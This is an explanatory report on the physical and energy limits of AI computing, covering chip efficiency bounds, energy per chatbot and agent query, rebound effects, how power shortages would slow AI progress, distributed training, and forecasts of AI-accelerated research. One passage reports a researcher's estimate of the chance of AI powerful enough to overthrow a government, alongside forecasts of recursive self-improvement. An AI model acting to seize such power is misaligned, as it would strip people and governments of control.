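Ordinary chips constantly erase bits. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its input bits are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the gate keeps no record of which. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) notes that most processors can discard up to one bit per gate each clock cycle.

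Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that an 8-bit operation must erase about ten bits. Landauer's bound would then allow about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about 8 million times as many as the GB300 achieves.

Conventional chips will stop improving long before they reach Landauer's bound. A transistor working at the bound would make constant errors, because random heat could flip its bits, and reliable storage probably takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. Even a 4-bit multiplication requires switching at least 30 or so transistors, and the chip also has to charge the wires between them. The wiring for each transistor on an H100 is roughly 240 nanometres long, and charging it to 0.7 volts takes about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, more than 8,000 times Landauer's bound. Smaller transistors allow shorter wires, but the energy per unit of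 length hardly changes unless the voltage falls, and transistors become unreliable at very low voltages.

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) combined the ranges for transistors, wires and voltage. Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. This is about 200 times the H100's efficiency, assuming that an operation's energy grows with the square of its precision. They give even odds that efficiency will stop improving by the time it reaches that level.

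If efficiency improves by 40% a year, a 200-fold gain takes about 16 years, so chips would reach the limit around 2038, counting from the H100 in 2022. The 200-fold estimate is uncertain by a factor of five in either direction, which moves the date to 2033 or 2043. At 26% a year, chips would reach the limit around 2045 under the 200-fold estimate. The GB300's actual 4-bit efficiency leaves room for a 440-fold gain, or about 18 more years at 40%, because real chips save less energy from lower precision than the calculation assumes.

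S&P Global reports that Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, has a roadmap for a 10,000-fold gain in performance per watt by 2040. Even if the company is counting from 2018, when it set its previous target, that gain is well above Ho and colleagues' central estimate, so better transistors alone are unlikely to deliver it.

The estimate by Ho and colleagues excludes reversible computing, in which a chip keeps enough information to work backwards from its outputs and so doesn't have to erase bits. It also excludes analogue and optical computing. Photonics could therefore matter more in the 2040s than in the 2030s, if electronic chips have stalled by then. But a photonic processor would still rely on electronic converters and memory, which face many of the same limits.

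### Energy per query

The best public measurement of a chatbot's energy use comes from Google. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. Google metered the servers that ran Gemini and divided the energy by the number of prompts. Of that 0.24 watt-hours, AI chips used 0.14, ordinary processors and memory 0.06, idle backup machines 0.02, and cooling and other overhead 0.02. Counting only busy AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres would have given 0.10 watt-hours. The measurement excludes training, users' devices and the internet connection between them and Google.

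To find the median of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, Google's researchers calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind the Gemini app, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. They chose this method because a small number of very demanding prompts would distort an average over all users. But those prompts still use electricity, so multiplying the median by the total number of prompts would probably underestimate Gemini's consumption.

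The median was 33 times lower than a year earlier. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. Moving most users to a smaller model would greatly lower this median, so the fall doesn't mean that Google's largest models became 33 times as efficient. Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference* describes research projecting a further gain of 1.5 to 5 times from better management of requests.

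Heavier uses take far more energy. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them all to cover AI chips, the rest of the server, and cooling and other overhead. The adjusted estimates exclude training and idle machines, which helps explain why the figure for a short answer is below the 0.6 watt-hours Ostrovsky gives for a chatbot message.

| Task | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Main weakness of the estimate |
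|---|---|---|---|
| Short chatbot answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | Few companies publish figures |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | Nine of ten estimates come from one modelling study |
| Short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | Covers only openly available models |
| One task given to an AI agent | 150 | 60–290 | Based on one user's records |
| A programmer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | Based on two users' records |

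The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated from his own history of using AI agents that his median request used about 600 times as much energy as a chatbot query, according to Fast Company Middle East.

Agents use so much energy because they call the model repeatedly, and the model rereads the work so far on each call. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found that stored context made up 94.8% of the tokens that coding agents processed. Rereading a stored token takes less energy than processing a new one, but no AI company has published how much less. One analyst in Bahi's database assumes 39 watt-hours per million stored tokens, 390 per million new input tokens and 1,950 per million output tokens. On those figures, rereading would take between 27% and 65% of an agent's energy, depending on how the other 5.2% of tokens divide between input and output. Hausfather assumes that a stored token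 takes between 1% and 25% of the energy of a new one, and this wide range is the main reason his total is so uncertain.

### Why total use still rises

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while the world's total electricity use grew by 3%, according to the IEA. Consumption at AI-focused centres rose by 50%, even though the IEA says the energy used per AI task was falling by at least a factor of ten a year.

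If AI data centres had only run one unchanging kind of task, these figures would mean they ran 15 times as many in 2025. The main AI companies reported three times as many users, so each user would have needed to run five times as many tasks. But much of the growth probably came from training and harder tasks.

Simple chatbot queries can't account for much of the electricity that data centres use. The IEA calculates that 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use 3.6 TWh a year if each took 1 watt-hour, which is a high estimate. That is less than 1% of data centre consumption. Agents could use far more. If a billion people each asked for 20 short answers and gave agents ten tasks a day, Bahi estimates that the average draw would be 63 GW, close to that of all the world's data centres in 2026. This figure only illustrates the possible scale, because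 it assumes very heavy use and no further gains in efficiency.

### The rebound effect

Greater efficiency can increase consumption. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that better steam engines had made Britain burn more coal, because people found many more uses for steam power once it was cheaper. Economists call the extra use a rebound effect, and they call it the Jevons paradox when total consumption grows.

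The size of the rebound depends on price elasticity, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. At an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles the amount people buy. Suppose new chips and software halve both the price of an AI task and the electricity it needs:

| Elasticity | Tasks, compared with before | Electricity, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times |
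| 1 | 2 times | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 1.41 times |

Total electricity use rises only if the elasticity is above 1.

This example assumes the price falls as fast as energy use. A technology that saved only electricity would lower the price much less, because electricity is about 5% of the cost of AI computing. Halving the electricity per task would lower the price by 2.5%. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, people would run only about 4% more tasks, and total electricity use would fall by 48%.

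AI has had a stronger rebound than that because the same advances also make the hardware cheaper to use. AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, slightly faster than performance per watt. If the price of computing falls in proportion, electricity use rises when the price elasticity of demand for computing is above about 0.84.

#### Will the rebound last?

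The evidence so far fits a high elasticity. AI companies' revenue rose fivefold in a year while the price of a given task fell steeply. If nothing else had changed, revenue could have risen only if the elasticity were above 1. But AI also became more capable and better known, so people would have bought more even at the old price. We therefore can't tell from revenue how much of the growth came from efficiency.

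The best reason to expect the rebound to last is that AI agents don't need a person's attention. Chatbot use is limited by how much people can read, but a company can run a thousand agents overnight if their work is worth more than it costs, and lower costs make more of that work worth doing. Developers also tend to use efficiency gains for larger models, which attract more customers, as Ostrovsky points out. S&P Global expects efficiency gains to cut the extra capacity AI needs by perhaps tens of percent, but not to stop the growth.

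The history of data centres gives some reason to doubt that demand for AI will outgrow efficiency gains. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that data centres' computing work grew more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only about 6%. Computing became much cheaper in those years, but demand grew only slightly faster than efficiency. Electricity use could stay nearly flat again if most people get as much AI as they want, or if agents turn out to be less useful than companies hope.

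Efficiency gains seem unlikely to reduce the demand for power in the next few years. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If the chips' efficiency improves by 40% a year, the power needed to run each quarter's new chips still grows by about 80% a year. A repeat of the 2010s would require either a sharp fall in orders or much faster gains in efficiency.

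### What a photonic chip would be worth

When the power supply limits how much computation a site can do, a more efficient chip lets the owner do more with the same supply. In the earlier case of a tenfold cut in the energy for arithmetic, a 1 GW site could either do 35% more computation or use 26% less power. At $60 per megawatt-hour, using less power would save about $137 million a year, or just over 1% of the site's total costs.

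A data center owner short of power would almost certainly use an efficiency gain to do more computation rather than to draw less power. The owner would have to buy more hardware to use the freed power, and might not be able to get it during a shortage of chips or memory. But the extra computation could be available years before a new grid connection. The site's electricity bill and its demand on the grid would stay the same.

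If power were plentiful, the 1% saving would be the only reason to buy the photonic chips, so they could cost hardly any more than electronic chips of the same speed. Their makers therefore have the most to gain if power stays scarce.

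## What a power shortage would do to AI progress

A power shortage would slow AI progress long before stopping it. On many tests, a model's performance rises roughly with the logarithm of its training computation, so going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP brings about as much improvement as going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. Developers have made steady gains by multiplying their computation every year. With less new power, they would multiply it by a smaller factor, and each improvement would take longer.

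METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same training methods, so the comparison isolates the effect of computation. With ten times as much computation, the time horizon was about 2.8 times as long. The pattern held fairly well across a 10,000-fold range of computation, though two families are a small sample and the gains levelled off slightly at the top.

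### Power for the largest training runs

In August 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI forecast how much power the largest training run would need in 2030. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) uses this formula:

growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in hardware efficiency × growth in run length)

Spreading the same arithmetic over a longer training run reduces the power needed, because fewer chips run at once. If computation grows fourfold a year, efficiency grows 40% and run length grows 26%, power grows about 2.3-fold, close to the 2.2-fold growth Epoch AI had observed.

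The forecast assumes that each year computation keeps growing about 4.2-fold, efficiency improves by 33% to 52%, and runs lengthen by only 10% to 20%. It assumes slow growth in run length because many runs already last about 100 days. A run of more than about 15 months would make little sense, since a rival could start later with better chips and algorithms and finish at the same time with a better model. Under these assumptions, power demand grows 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. Starting from a trend value of about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025, the largest run would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

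Construction is ahead of this schedule so far. The forecast implies that the largest training run would use roughly 360 to 600 MW at the end of November 2026, when Colossus 2 had about 1.7 GW including cooling. A run may not use all of a site's power, so the true lead is probably smaller. The largest site planned for 2028, at roughly 3 GW including cooling, is also above the forecast for that year. The low end of the 2030 range therefore looks easily achievable. The high end would require more than five times the power of that 2028 site within about two years, almost certainly spread across several locations.

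EPRI acknowledges a weakness in the formula, which treats the three growth rates as independent. A developer that can't lengthen its training runs further may accept slower growth in computation instead of building a bigger cluster. The rebound effect could also offset gains in chip efficiency. The forecast describes what developers would want but doesn't model whether anyone could supply it.

Epoch AI did look at supply in an earlier study, from 2024, and concluded that training computation could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, when the largest run would need over 5 GW. Shortages of power, chips or data might stop the trend soon afterwards. The study predates the gigawatt sites and the present memory shortage, so it is now mainly useful as an early forecast that construction has kept up with.

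### A slowdown in numbers

Suppose the power available to AI developers grows by 30% a year when it would otherwise have doubled. As before, chips improve 1.4 times a year and algorithms threefold. Multiplying these gives the growth in effective computation, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms:

plentiful power: 2 × 1.4 × 3 = 8.4 times a year

scarce power: 1.3 × 1.4 × 3 ≈ 5.5 times a year

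After three years, effective computation has grown 593-fold with plentiful power and 163-fold with scarce power. Developers with plentiful power would have passed 163-fold after about 2.4 years, so those with scarce power are only about seven months behind. They would need another nine months to reach 593-fold.

The delay is short because added power accounts for only about a third of the growth in effective computation, measured on a logarithmic scale. If power stopped growing, effective computation would still rise 4.2-fold a year, and after three years developers would be about a year behind where they would otherwise have been.

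Doubling is also a generous baseline for the whole industry. From the rough estimate of 44 GW in late 2026, annual doubling would take the world's AI capacity to about 350 GW in three years. With 30% annual growth, it would reach 97 GW, close to the 100 GW or more that EPRI projected for 2030. So the "scarce" path is roughly what Epoch AI and EPRI expected for the industry.

### When better algorithms also need computation

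The seven-month figure assumes that algorithms improve at the same speed no matter how much computation researchers have. But researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and most ideas fail.

Whitfill and colleagues assume the opposite, that algorithmic progress depends only on the computation available for experiments. In their model, if computation grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress and the growth of the time horizon soon slow by half too.

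In the example above, physical computation grows 1.82-fold a year with scarce power and 2.8-fold with plentiful power. On a logarithmic scale, growth with scarce power is 58% as fast, so algorithms improve 1.9-fold a year rather than threefold. Effective computation then grows only 3.4-fold a year, and the delay after three years doubles to 15 months. The table shows other cases.

| Yearly growth in power | Effective computation, algorithms unaffected | Delay after 3 years | Effective computation, algorithms slowed too | Delay after 3 years |
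|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.4 times | none | 8.4 times | none |
| 60% | 6.7 times | 4 months | 5.3 times | 8 months |
| 30% | 5.5 times | 7 months | 3.4 times | 15 months |
| 0% | 4.2 times | 12 months | 2.0 times | 24 months |

Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that halving the growth of computation at OpenAI would then cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% in the simpler version. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff had been growing much more slowly than its computing. This result would no longer hold if AI could do the researchers' work.

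In the same model, a long slowdown delays distant goals the most. Whitfill and colleagues applied it to a 2025 forecast of OpenAI's spending, in which the growth of computing slows from about 2028. Agents with a 50% success rate on month-long tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents with an 80% success rate would arrive seven years late, because more of the progress towards them would happen after the slowdown began. These dates are now doubtful because they rest on an old spending forecast and a rate of progress that some companies have since exceeded.

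### Training across many sites

A developer that can't get 10 GW in one place might get it in 23 places. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works out how to do this with data centres beside existing gas plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW to spare. A ring of optical fibre 4,800 km long would connect them. Training would go like this:

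1. Every site keeps a full copy of the model and processes part of a large batch of text.
2. Each site calculates how its part of the batch should change the model's weights.
3. The sites pass these changes around the ring and add them up.
4. Every site makes the same combined change to its copy and starts on the next batch.

Under Epoch AI's assumptions, the third step would add less than 5% to the training time, or at most five days to a 100-day run. The assumed model has 72 trillion weights, far more than any model with published details, and trains on batches of 1.1 billion tokens. The sites would take about 4.8 seconds to process each batch, then exchange a 16-bit number for every weight, or about 1.15 million billion bits. Over links that carry 6 million billion bits a second, this would take about 190 milliseconds, plus 24 milliseconds for the light to travel the distance. Sites could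 hide some of this delay by sending the first results while still calculating the rest.

Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost only about $410 million, with $290 million for fibre and $120 million for switches. The data centres would cost about $90 billion to build and their servers another $150 billion, so even a network ten times as expensive would add less than 2% to the total.

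Developers already do this on a smaller scale. Google has trained Gemini models at data centres in more than one metropolitan area, and Nvidia has trained a model with 340 billion weights across two sites 1,000 km apart. But a network of 23 sites has more parts that can fail, needs more complicated software, and requires permits in many states. Future training methods might also need more communication than the ring could handle. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large sites and to spread out only when they can't find enough power in one place.

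Spreading a training run across sites solves the problem of delivering power to one site, but it does not add firm capacity to the grid. Rock Springs in Maryland, the plant with the most spare capacity in Epoch AI's design, produces 2% of its potential output in a year because it runs only at times of peak demand. PJM is already short of firm capacity and needs the plant most at those times, so a data centre next door would have to switch off or run on batteries. Other sites in the ring could take over its part of the batch, so the run would slow down a little but not stop.

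Some groups go further and train models on scattered computers over the ordinary internet. The computation used in these projects is growing about twentyfold a year, but Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to match that of frontier developers before 2030.

### Who would get the scarce power

AI developers need power for training, for experiments and for serving customers. In August 2025 Epoch AI put the split at roughly a third each, though it varies between companies. A shortage would probably change the split, because only serving customers brings in money straight away.

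A hypothetical company divides 3 GW equally among inference, training and experiments. It plans to double all three next year, to a total of 6 GW, but its power supply grows only 30%, to 3.9 GW. If it serves every customer it planned for, inference takes 2 GW, which leaves 1.9 GW for training and experiments. That is slightly less than the 2 GW they use now and 52.5% less than the planned 4 GW, even though the company's total power is only 35% below plan.

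With chips 1.4 times as efficient, research would still get 33% more computation than the year before. But if algorithmic progress depends entirely on computation, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, the logarithm of effective computation would grow at little more than a quarter of the planned rate. A shortage could therefore slow progress by a much larger proportion than it reduces total power.

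A company has good reasons not to go that far. It can raise prices, limit heavy users or move customers to a smaller model. If it neglects training, a rival will soon offer something better. Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 that developers should use similar amounts of computation for training and inference, because a better-trained model needs less computation to give an equally good answer. That argument also applies in a shortage, but a company with debts may not be able to wait for the benefit.

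Experiments are the easiest to cut because nobody outside the company notices at first. The damage would appear later as slower improvement in algorithms. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their computing. If several did so regularly, outsiders could see whether a shortage was hurting research before the effects reached new models.

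The leading developers could avoid much of the shortage by outbidding other users, but only for a while. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says about a third of the computing capacity coming online in 2026 is for OpenAI and Anthropic. If their share rose to half, they would get 50% more new capacity even if the world added no more than the year before. Another 50% increase would then require a share of three quarters.

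### Energy timetables and AI forecasts

Whether new energy technology comes in time depends on when AI reaches the abilities people are waiting for. In the autumn of 2026, several well-known forecasts of that date moved much closer.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought this was probably most of a decade away, and AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Patel argues that AI research, like mathematics, has many goals that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen.

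In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI will speed up AI research so much that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Other forecasts give equally short timelines. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that the AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all mental work by the end of 2027, though Tadepalli thinks this is unlikely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows development.

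These people forecast somewhat different events, so the table groups them only roughly. It lists their dates beside the energy timetables from earlier sections, using the central case for fusion.

| Date of the AI milestone | Closest forecast | Power that could matter | Fusion | Photonic processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | Kokotajlo | Plants already under construction | None, or a first trickle | Trials |
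| 2030 | Patel's latest date | On-site plants that companies order now | 50 MW at best | First complete systems at best |
| 2040 | Erdil's median | Nearly any kind of plant | About 4.5 GW | Possibly in wide use |
| 2050 | Well after Erdil's median | Nearly any kind of plant | Over 100 GW | Possibly needed, if electronic chips have stalled |

If Patel is right, fusion and photonic processors will come too late to affect how AI reaches the milestone. On the earlier calculations, three years of scarce power would delay it by 7 to 15 months, which is far too little time for fusion to be ready. The energy decisions that matter would be those companies have already made, or will make in the next year or so, about gas turbines, engines, fuel cells and batteries.

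Under Erdil's median, photonics could contribute more than fusion, which in 2040 would supply less than 5% of the power used by even a 100 GW AI industry. Many data centres could have photonic processors by then, but the gain might be modest. If the processors let a site do 35% more computation with the same power, that would equal about nine weeks of progress on the scarce-power path.

A median of 2040 also means an even chance that full automation comes after 2040. Fusion is most likely to matter in those later decades, especially if AI progress is slow because gas plants, grids and chip factories can't be built fast enough. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy by 2030 can still invest in fusion, but only because of what an AI-driven economy will need afterwards.

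### If AI does the research

The short forecasts depend largely on AI speeding up its own development. METR investigated this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

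The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative.

If the effect is real and keeps growing, a power shortage matters much less. Suppose AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, so that the computation needed for a given result fell ninefold a year. Even with power growing by only 30%, effective computation would rise about 16-fold a year, twice as fast as in the plentiful-power case without automation. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Patel (2026)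 imagines in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that automated researchers make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

The main disagreement is whether they could do this with a fixed amount of computing. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect it, and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Automated researchers would still have to run experiments, and more good ideas are of little use without the computing to test them.

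Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that counts both inputs:

speed of software progress ∝ research labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

After three years on the scarce-power path, developers would have about 27% of the computing they would otherwise have had. If research kept its share of computing, software would advance 56% as fast, according to the formula. To make up the difference, AI would have to make each researcher about 2.9 times as fast.

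It is hard to say whether AI already does that. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff said AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. But Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold gain would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models, which few of them would accept. In a survey of OpenAI's researchers, the median respondent would give up 30% of the team's computing or 40% of its staff to keep using frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. By Tadepalli's calculation, these answers imply that the newer models made researchers only about 1.3 times as fast. The survey is better evidence than the polls because it made people weigh AI against other things they valued. If the 1.3 figure is right, AI assistance would not yet make up for three years of scarce power.

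Tadepalli also argues that METR overestimated AI's contribution to the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause, but not faster growth in computation for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computation, and once Tadepalli accounts for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If this is right, part of the acceleration attributed to AI came from Anthropic having more chips and power, and a power shortage would slow that part.

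Automating AI research also adds to the demand for power, because automated researchers run on the same chips as other AI work. Patel cites OpenAI's report that the tenth of its researchers who use coding agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day at the start of summer 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August. During a shortage, these agents would draw on the same limited power as the experiments they design.
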